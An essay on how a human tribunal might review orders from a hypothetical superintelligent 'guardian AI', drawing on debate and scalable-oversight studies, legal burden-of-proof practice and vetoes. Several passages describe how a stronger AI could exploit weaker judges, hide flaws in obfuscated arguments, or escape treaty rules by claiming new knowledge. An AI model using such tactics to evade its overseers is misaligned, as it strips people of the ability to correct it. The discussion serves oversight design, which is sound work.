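*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debates in ordinary language. Two AI systems that had read a science-fiction story debated a question about its plot, and a judge who had not read the story then answered the question. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after questioning a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 88% after reading a debate. AI judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when single advisers were.

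The judges in that study knew less than the debaters but did not necessarily reason less well. They also had a big advantage, because a program showed them whether each quotation from the story was genuine. The guardian AI's tribunal would be in a similar position when judging what the laboratory's freezers contain.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing a gap in ability. It used nine tasks, including mathematics and logic, with AI judges that were mostly weaker than the debaters. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every task. But when they could see everything the debaters saw, they did little or no better with debate than alone.

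In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues published a larger study of human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked people about unfamiliar scientific developments, such as "mirror life", and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken view. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned one adviser. The drop could easily be due to chance.

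| Judges | Before or without help | After one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, story questions (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judges, story questions (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People, science questions (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% or 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, science questions (Carro and colleagues) | 84.9% | Not tested | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B, science questions (Carro and colleagues) | 72.3% | Not tested | 47.5% |

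The human result is encouraging but modest. Guessing would have scored 50%, and the people who read debates started lower than the others, which left them more room to improve. The published percentages imply groups of only about 90 and 80 judges, too few to show that the final scores really differed. Among AI judges, debate helped GPT-5.2 but made Gemma, a very small model, much worse.

Some judges may do better if the two systems try to resolve their disagreement rather than win. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this approach beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest AI judges, but did slightly worse for stronger ones. A tribunal facing a superintelligence would be a very weak judge, so this approach might suit it. But the two systems could agree on a wrong answer.

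Even the best of these scores would not justify overruling an accurate guardian AI. In the experiments, each side was right half the time, but the guardian AI is wrong far less often. If 1% of its orders are wrong, as before, and judges correctly classify 88% of wrong orders and 88% of right ones after a debate, only about 7% of the orders they want to overrule would be wrong. So the tribunal should use debate mainly to find something it can check, like the missing filter, rather than to form a general impression of who argued better.

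### A flaw that neither side can find

Debate fails if a false argument contains a mistake that the honest side cannot locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and gives testing whether a number is prime as an example.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. Bob can prove her wrong with a quick test, but the test doesn't reveal the number's factors. Alice then divides her claim into 1,000 smaller ones, each that a certain range contains no factor. At least one of these must be false, but neither she nor Bob can tell which. If only one is false and Bob picks a range at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the mistake. A judge who examines the argument one piece at a time will see a long series of true statements. Bob never lost such a contest over the primes below 16, because he could always tell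 which half was wrong.

The judge in this example could run the quick test, but the tribunal has no such test for the 20% chance of a pandemic after an escape. That estimate might be the product of ten factors, such as how well the virus binds to human cells and how many people already have immunity. If each factor were 26% too high, the estimate would be ten times too high, even though each factor might look reasonable. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack overconfidence. But a 26% error could easily fall within an honest margin of uncertainty.

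The 2025 paper deals with hidden flaws by changing Bob's job. Alice, the "prover", still breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the "estimator", now estimates the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice can then challenge a probability as too high or too low, and the debate moves to that part.

In the example with 1,000 ranges, Bob could give each smaller claim a 99.9% chance of being true. If he treats them as independent, the chance that all 1,000 are true is about 37%, so the judge should not accept Alice's conclusion. Alice can defend it only by showing that Bob has misjudged a particular part, which she can't do if neither of them can tell the false part from the others.

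This works only for arguments that still hold when the probabilities are slightly wrong. If Bob had given each part 99.99% instead, the chance that they were all true would have been about 90%. An honest guardian AI could therefore lose because its best argument for a correct order was too sensitive to small errors. It would have to find a more robust argument, and for some true claims there may not be one. The protocol deals with the objection by letting the judge refuse to be persuaded, which is safer than accepting a hidden mistake but would leave some real dangers in place.

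Debaters may also learn to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which training against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit its errors. If human judges have predictable weaknesses, a superintelligence would presumably find them.

### Where a trial differs from a debate

Courts have long relied on opposing lawyers to help non-expert judges. A hearing over the laboratory's research would look much like a debate, but the theory of debate depends on assumptions that real trials often do not meet.

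Trials and AI debates both have two sides with opposing interests, but AI debaters may choose what to argue. If both think the order is right, both can say so. A lawyer has to defend the client, and an AI hired by the laboratory would have to look for the best case against the order even if it found the order sensible. Most of the experiments also assigned sides, so they resemble trials more than the original proposal does. Kenton and colleagues let some systems choose their own answers. Judges believed a single adviser as often when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one, but they were much better at noticing a wrong choice in a debate.

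An opponent matters most when the judge is unsure. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI systems could persuade unsure people of falsehoods as easily as of truths. People who were confident of the truth were harder to mislead. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

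Equal skill would be much harder to arrange. The company in *Tetra Laval* could hire economists as good as the European Commission's, but no scientist the laboratory could hire would be as good as a superintelligence. On the Elo scale, which compares the strength of chess players, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about 10 points in 11 games. If the guardian AI had the same lead in debating skill, it would usually beat the laboratory's AI even when the evidence was evenly balanced.

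*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) uses such ratings to estimate how often a weaker overseer can control a stronger system in four games, including debate. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate of the four for a given gap in ability, but all four did worse as the stronger system improved.

Engels also studies a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then helps oversee the next. This could give the tribunal a capable opponent for the guardian AI without judges having to vet that opponent directly. But mistakes would accumulate along the chain. If each of five steps worked 90% of the time, the whole chain would work only 59% of the time.

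A copy of the guardian AI would immediately be an equal opponent in a debate. But if the guardian had misunderstood the treaty's purpose, the copy probably would have too, and it might not be motivated to expose the error. An AI from another company would be less likely to share the mistake but might be a weaker debater.

Debate also needs facts that both sides must accept, such as the verified quotations in Khan's experiment. A trial can establish similar facts through inspections and documents. The tribunal would need its own inspectors, because a debate over the filters would be worthless if the judges had to rely on the guardian AI's photographs.

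The rules for winning also differ. In the debate that Irving and colleagues propose, a system can win by refuting one of its opponent's statements. This keeps debates short, but human judges may find it strange, since a court might reasonably uphold a 1,000-page order that gets the name of one virus wrong. For the tribunal to use this kind of debate, each side would have to say in advance which claims its case depends on.

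### AI advisers for the judges

The judges could also have their own AI advisers. An adviser could read the whole record overnight and suggest questions for the hearing, which would help with the shortage of time that made quiet deference likely. It could also point to documents that contradict the order, and the judges could read those themselves. Asking one adviser whether the order is right would be much less useful, because the judges would be in the same position as the people whom a single adviser failed to help.

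Several advisers would help only if they made different mistakes. Suppose each of three advisers is right 80% of the time. If they err independently, all three will be wrong in only 0.8% of cases. If they are copies of one model that always gives the same answer, all three will be wrong in 20% of cases, and the judges will learn nothing extra from their agreement. Models from the same maker are likely to fall between these extremes, because they share training data and methods. Even rival companies train their models on much of the same text.

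Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges read a debate and then discuss the case. In panels built from a single model, judges who were outnumbered after reading the debate gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6%. In mixed panels, outnumbered judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%. The mixed panels also used different invented personalities, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

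Human judges did best in the same study when they voted without discussing the debate first. Groups improved from 45.8% to 65.3% when confident votes were given more weight, and discussion added nothing. The tribunal should therefore collect each adviser's opinion before any of them sees what the others think.

Lean users already do something similar when they run checkers that different people wrote in different programming languages. Every checker applies the same precise rules, so a disagreement between them reveals a bug, but two advisers who disagree about whether a risk is "serious" might both be reasoning well.

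AI models have been much less impressive at judgments of that sort than at mathematics. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer, using 92 pairs. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, while the researchers' own accuracy was an estimated 77%. Fable 5 needed its maximum reasoning effort to reach 60%, and scored 48% at low effort. No other model clearly beat chance.

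The "correct" answers in this test were only researchers' preferences, so a model that disagreed with them might sometimes have had the better judgment. Researchers agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals, and 68% of the time for judgments they held with strong confidence after a discussion.

But some of the models' mistakes had nothing to do with taste. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. On 18 pairs written for the same question, accuracy rose by 17 points when the researchers removed the question.

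Both weaknesses would matter in the laboratory's case. An adviser might favour whichever side's brief it read first, or prefer the order that best answered the guardian AI's description of the problem. The judges could catch the first fault by running the adviser twice and swapping the briefs the second time. They could catch the second only if they noticed that the guardian AI had framed the problem badly.

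## What would a human court need for its review to count?

Advisers and debates help a court only where a dispute contains something the judges can check. The laboratory's case contains several disputes, since the state can challenge the guardian AI's order in at least six ways. The table uses the earlier treaty limit of 1 in 200 and the two parts of the AI's estimate, a 10% chance of an escape and a 20% chance that an escape would lead to a pandemic.

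| Question | Could human judges decide it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Was the order within the mandate? | Alone | They can read the treaty and compare the AI's own estimate with the limit |
| Was it the right laboratory? | Alone | Inventories and addresses settle it |
| Did the AI treat like cases alike? | With help | They need its figures for other laboratories, and someone to say which ones are comparable |
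| Was a milder measure available? | With help | Engineers can test filters, and the laboratory has every reason to suggest alternatives |
| Is the predicted risk real? | Partly with help, partly not at all | Accident records bear on the 10%, but no safe experiment could test the 20% |
| Is the risk worth the loss? | Alone, if they accept the forecasts | It is a choice between values, and being cleverer gives the AI no special right to make it |

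The judges should take the questions in roughly this order, because an earlier one may decide the case before they reach the fifth. If new filters would bring the risk below the limit, as in the earlier example, the state wins on the fourth question and the judges don't need to assess the AI's virology.

But the AI's answers to the earlier questions can raise the fifth again. Suppose it spared another laboratory with the same safety record and explains that the viruses there bind less easily to human cells. The judges can see that it treated the two laboratories differently, but they can't tell whether the difference in binding is large enough to justify that.

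If no milder measure would work and the AI has a good answer to everything else, the order depends on the 20% figure. If the true figure is 2%, the research carries a risk of 1 in 500 and the treaty permits it, but nobody in the courtroom can show this. The treaty's drafters cannot make the question easier to answer, but they can try to keep it out of court or decide in advance which side loses when it comes up.

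### Rules that a judge can apply

The treaty could keep the question out of court by letting the AI close a laboratory only under rules that judges can apply themselves. The rules might allow closure if a laboratory holds a listed virus without two independent barriers against escape, or has had two leaks in five years. The AI would still find the laboratories that broke the rules, probably much faster than human inspectors, but its forecasts would no longer be a legal reason for closing one.

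Courts already review more strictly where regulations set a technical standard. The Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, described its practice to ACA-Europe for *Redefining the Terms and Limits of Judicial Review* (2026), a survey of 31 supreme administrative courts. Where such a standard exists, the Dutch judges check fully whether an authority has met it. If there is no regulation and the experts' documents differ, the judges ask only whether the authority's choice among them was unreasonable.

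The drawback is that a danger isn't covered until the states add it to the list. If they update the list of viruses every six months, adding a newly discovered danger will take three months on average, and longer if they argue about it. In the meantime, the AI could publish a warning, which the state concerned could act on or ignore.

ACA-Europe reports that the standards in some German pollution rules bind the courts unless reliable new scientific knowledge has overtaken those standards. A treaty could include the same exception to keep its technical rules from going out of date, but someone would have to decide what counts as reliable new knowledge. If the AI's word were enough, it could escape a rule by claiming that new knowledge had overtaken it.

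There would also be pressure to widen the mandate. If an unlisted virus escaped and killed thousands of people after the AI had warned about it, many states would want to add "or any comparable danger" to the list. The tribunal would then have to decide which dangers are comparable, and to do that it would have to rely again on estimates it cannot check.

### Who loses when nobody can tell

Human courts often have to decide cases that even experts cannot settle, and ACA-Europe asked how they do it. Courts in Belgium, Greece and Latvia, among others, accept the authority's choice if it is reasonable. Other courts apply the burden of proof, so whoever had to prove the point loses. In Denmark the burden generally falls on the party that wants to change the status quo. In Finland the authority usually has to show that its decision rests on acceptable grounds.

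Sweden instead puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a permit. The applicant must show that the activity will not harm health or the environment, and any remaining uncertainty counts against them. A company planning a wind farm, for instance, has to prove that the farm will not threaten the local bats. Swedish judges described this practice in *The role of science in environmental adjucation* (2019), a set of answers for EUFJE, a European forum of environmental judges. If the tribunal followed the Danish rule, the guardian AI would lose on the 20%, because it wants to stop research already under way, but under the Swedish rule the laboratory would lose on the same evidence.

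A treaty could go further than the Danish rule and make any order invalid unless the judges are satisfied that it is justified. France has a partial precedent. In June 2018 its Constitutional Council, which can strike down laws before they take effect, ruled on a law that let officials base decisions about individuals solely on an algorithm. Opponents objected that some algorithms revise their own rules, so officials would not know which rules an algorithm had applied. The Council upheld the law but required the responsible officials to understand the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. Officials therefore cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that rewrites its own rules without their control and approval.

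The Council similarly concluded that officials may not rely on an algorithm alone if disclosing how it works would reveal a protected secret. So however accurate an algorithm is, the French state may not let it decide a case by itself without explaining how it works.

But the ruling requires officials only to explain how the algorithm treated someone, not to prove that the result was right, so it falls well short of reversing the burden of proof. It also covers only decisions based entirely on an algorithm. A superintelligence could probably meet the explanation requirement even for a bad order.

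Reversing the burden could lead the court to set aside more wrong orders, but also many more right ones. In the earlier example, losing parties appealed 60 wrong orders and 495 right ones. Suppose, for illustration, that under the narrow test, which looks for a demonstrably false claim, the court sets aside 30% of the wrong orders and 1% of the right ones. That is 18 wrong orders and about 5 right ones. Now suppose that under a reversed burden the AI can convince the judges to uphold 70% of its right orders but only 10% of its wrong ones. The court would then set aside 54 wrong orders and about 149 right ones.

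Compared with the narrow test, the reversed burden sets aside 36 more wrong orders and 144 more right ones, so it is worthwhile only if upholding a wrong order does more than four times as much harm as setting aside a right one. That ratio was nine to one for the scientist whom the AI wanted to detain for life. In the laboratory's case it was about nine to one the other way, because a mistaken reversal could allow a pandemic. This suggests reversing the burden for orders that take away someone's liberty, but not for every order that stops an experiment. However, the laboratory's ratio rests on the AI's own disputed estimate.

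The 10% is also an optimistic assumption. If the AI could persuade the judges of its wrong orders as often as its right ones, the reversed burden would remove 18 wrong orders, no more than the narrow test, and still remove 149 right ones. The reversed burden would also encourage weak appeals, since a laboratory with no real case would have a 30% chance of winning.

More appeals mean more delay, so the treaty must specify what happens to the research in the meantime. If the risk is spread evenly over ten years, letting the research run for another 90 days would cause about 5,000 deaths on average by the AI's figures, and about 25 by the laboratory's. Pausing it for 90 days would lead to at most about 500 deaths that early vaccines would have prevented. The treaty could let an order to pause the research take effect at once but lapse after 90 days unless the AI had satisfied the tribunal. The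 judges could do little before then. According to ACA-Europe, Dutch judges usually just weigh the two sides' interests in urgent hearings, because such hearings do not suit highly technical questions.

### Questions for people only

Another design gives the AI and people different kinds of questions. The AI would estimate how likely a pandemic is, and people would decide how much risk to accept. The treaty would also contain limits that no estimate could override. It might forbid the AI to detain anyone without trial, close a newspaper or parliament, or change the tribunal's powers or budget. Flat prohibitions like these are among the most reliable limits a treaty could contain, because judges can enforce them without any science.

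Leaving the question of acceptable risk to people is harder, because the forecasts may leave little to decide. By the AI's figures, the research would kill ten times as many people as it saved. Nearly everyone who accepted those figures would stop the research, so whoever controls the figures largely controls the choice. People would keep more control if they set the limit before anyone applied it to a particular laboratory. A parliament that has already set the limit at 1 in 200 has decided for itself how much risk to accept, and the AI cannot change that decision by describing one case more vividly.

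The estimate also contains hidden value judgments. Before the AI estimates the chance of a pandemic, somebody has to decide whether an outbreak that kills 10,000 people counts as one. If the AI chooses the definition, it has answered a reserved question without anybody noticing.

This design delays decisions whenever a new question of value comes up, because a legislature has to debate it. In an emergency, states may be tempted to let the AI answer just this once. The fixed limits carry a different risk, because a forbidden act might one day be the only way to prevent a disaster.

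The drafters may also choose the wrong limits. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed an AI that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. A critic wanted individual rights that no majority could override. Yudkowsky declined to build them in from the start, predicting that of any ten such rights, he "would get at least three Wrong". A treaty could allow amendments, but that would also make the limits easier to remove.

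### A single final veto

Yudkowsky offered the critic a "Last Judge". Before the AI was irrevocably started, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness would look at the future it was predicted to produce and give "one bit of information", yes or no. The judge could stop the project but not ask for changes.

The ban on steering is meant to stop a few people from imposing their wishes on everyone else. Even refusals can become steering if the builders keep trying again. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts, and thought that anyone who wanted to look through sixteen was doing something wrong. By this standard, an ordinary court steers a great deal. If the tribunal rejects nine versions of an order and accepts the tenth, the judges have in effect chosen the order, and the AI has had nine chances to learn what they will accept.

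Yudkowsky had serious doubts about the Last Judge. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might be horrified by interracial marriage, and something in a good future would horrify us too. A judge might therefore veto an outcome because it was better than the present in ways that people today cannot appreciate. The judge would also face moral dilemmas with no obvious answer, such as whether to let infants grow into something other than human adults. Yudkowsky admitted that "if I wrote down ten such questions, I would not get ten correct answers". The role would be difficult to set up safely, and he was not sure it would be necessary.

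*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* places the veto before launch, when a refusal leaves humanity "no worse off than before". After ten years of a guardian AI, though, states might have closed their own agencies for preventing pandemics, and switching it off would leave everyone exposed. A tribunal whose only power was to shut the system down would have to give up 9,900 right orders a year to get rid of 100 wrong ones. It would hardly ever use that power without strong evidence that the system's aims were wrong.

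A final veto would therefore work better before launch and at fixed renewal dates, as long as states kept their own agencies running. It cannot replace review of individual orders, because the laboratory needs someone who can set aside one order without ending the whole arrangement. A veto also doesn't tell anyone what to build in place of the mistake it prevents, and *The proposal to add a last judge to an AI*, a later forum post, says that such an off switch does not make it less urgent to work out what the AI should aim at.

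### Scientists on the bench

The designs so far assume that the judges are lawyers, but the capability gap would be smaller if some were scientists. On Finland's Supreme Administrative Court, 12 of the 35 judges are experts, according to ACA-Europe. They work mainly at universities and similar institutions, but they sit in environmental, water and patent cases, and their votes count the same as the other judges'. On Germany's Federal Patent Court, engineers and scientists sit as full judges beside lawyers.

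Sweden's land and environment courts also have technical judges, whom the government appoints until retirement on the same terms as the judges who are lawyers. They help write the judgments, and two further experts join them in larger cases. Schultz says in slides for a judges' conference that technical judges can evaluate what specialists submit and ask the right questions at a hearing. The courts often ask applicants so many precise questions that the applicants have to hire experts to answer them.

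The Swedish judges told EUFJE that they often hear two professors make well-founded arguments for opposite conclusions, and that technical judges "hopefully" help them through "the jungle of arguments". They thought a legal test for weighing contradictory science would be nice, but could not see how one would work.

There is little direct evidence on whether technical training makes judges more accurate. *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?* (Baye and Wright, 2011) comes closest. It examined 714 American competition-law decisions from 1996 to 2006. Some judges had taken a basic economics course of about two and a half weeks. In simple cases, parties appealed the decisions of trained judges about 10 percentage points less often than those of untrained judges. In cases with complicated economic evidence, the training had no detectable effect.

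This roughly fits the idea that training closes small gaps and not large ones, but the evidence is weak. An appeal shows only that a party thought the judge was wrong. The study counted a case as complicated if the decision contained any of 14 terms, such as "regression" or "expert witness". Trained judges made only 97 of the 714 decisions, so the study could have missed a real effect in the complicated ones. Baye and Wright also cite research on the American appeals court that hears patent cases. That research found no difference in reversal rates between judges with technical backgrounds and judges without.

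A virologist on the tribunal would be a great help with the milder measures. She could check whether a proposed filter would stop particles of the right size, and whether the laboratories the AI used for comparison were really similar. On those questions, a few years of training may be enough to close the gap between a judge and the AI.

The 20% is different, because the laboratory already has virologists and they disagree with the AI. Adding a virologist to the bench gives the tribunal another opinion of the same kind. Suppose she is right 95% of the time and the AI is wrong in 1% of its orders. If she objected whenever she disagreed, then out of 10,000 orders she would object to 95 wrong ones and 495 right ones, so only 16% of her objections would be correct. That is much better than the 3.9% for the judge in the earlier example, who was right 80% of the time, but she should still not overrule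 the AI just because she disagrees with it. She might also be more tempted to do so than a lawyer would, because her disagreement would rest on real knowledge.

The expertise of a court's scientists matters as well as their number. India's National Green Tribunal has equal numbers of judges and scientific members, but *Courts and Expertise in Environment Dispute Resolution* reports that the government has tended to appoint officials who know only one narrow field. A tribunal reviewing a guardian AI might need a virologist for one case and a ventilation engineer for the next.

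Courts can instead appoint an expert for a single case. Cecil and Willging (1993), in *Court-Appointed Experts*, surveyed American federal trial judges and found that only 20% of those who replied had done this, about half of them just once. In cases with such experts, only two of 58 outcomes were inconsistent with the expert's guidance. In one case, a court-appointed doctor examined many workers who claimed that their working conditions had injured them. The jury followed the doctor's finding on every worker, sometimes for the worker and sometimes for the employer.

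The experts may have deserved this trust, and many judges said that other evidence mattered as much or more. But a court that appoints an expert because it cannot follow the evidence will also struggle to tell when the expert is wrong. In the laboratory's case, the choice of expert could decide the outcome, because a human expert would probably share the laboratory's doubts about the 20%, and an AI expert might share the guardian AI's mistakes.

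Experts cannot settle every question for a court, even when the gap between the judges and the decision-maker is small. The Dutch Council of State can consult an independent foundation of engineers, chemists and biologists, and does so in about 80 cases a year. ACA-Europe describes a recent dispute over the noise from two padel courts. A manual gave two conditions for measuring noise in any weather, and the parties disagreed about whether both had to be met. The foundation asked two people who had helped write the manual, and they gave opposite answers. It concluded that the text was open to both readings. If the drafters never agreed on an answer, a superintelligence could not have found the right one either.

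Courts with technical judges need not be slow. Growth Analysis, a Swedish government agency, studied permits for mines and quarries and found no evidence that creating the land and environment courts had changed how long permits took. But Sweden had used technical judges in environmental cases long before it created those courts, according to a talk published by EUFJE, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the judges themselves. The agency did find that larger court budgets might speed up the permit process.

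### Defer, confine or refuse

None of these designs lets the tribunal check the 20%. People who accept that can still disagree about whether to build a guardian AI and on what terms.

Some would accept deference. If judges make predictions worse whenever they interfere, a tribunal that leaves the 20% alone will save lives. It can still check the mandate, the facts and the hearing, and leave inspectors to audit the rest. The risk is that a system with a wrong aim could issue harmful orders for years based on estimates that no judge questioned. Defenders of this view should at least want the tribunal to be open about its deference. Each judgment could list which claims the judges had verified and which they had taken from the AI, so that nobody assumed the judges had verified them all.

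Others would confine the system to orders that a court can review. The tribunal's approval would then mean something, because the AI could act only when it could prove its case. But the rule would also stop the AI from acting on dangers when people cannot check the evidence, and nobody knows how many serious dangers are like that. The rule would give up very little if there are few, but it would defeat much of the guardian AI's purpose if only a far more capable mind can detect the worst ones. After a disaster that the AI had predicted but was not allowed to act on, frightened states might also remove the limits altogether, with less thought than the drafters had given to creating them.

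The third position is to refuse to delegate. Its supporters say nobody should hold a power that no court can check. Rost's finding that institutions cannot fix the failures of legitimacy and domination also supports this position. But states would then lose whatever protection the AI could have given them, including against other states that run dangerous laboratories.

States without a guardian AI might not escape the problem either. Their ministers would still ask AI systems for advice, and those who could not assess it would keep only what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority. A minister could then close the laboratory on the same 2-in-100 estimate, and an ordinary court would have to review the decision. But voters could remove that minister, and a country that distrusted the estimate could keep its own laboratories open. States could also create a guardian AI later, which might be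 much easier than abolishing one they had come to depend on.
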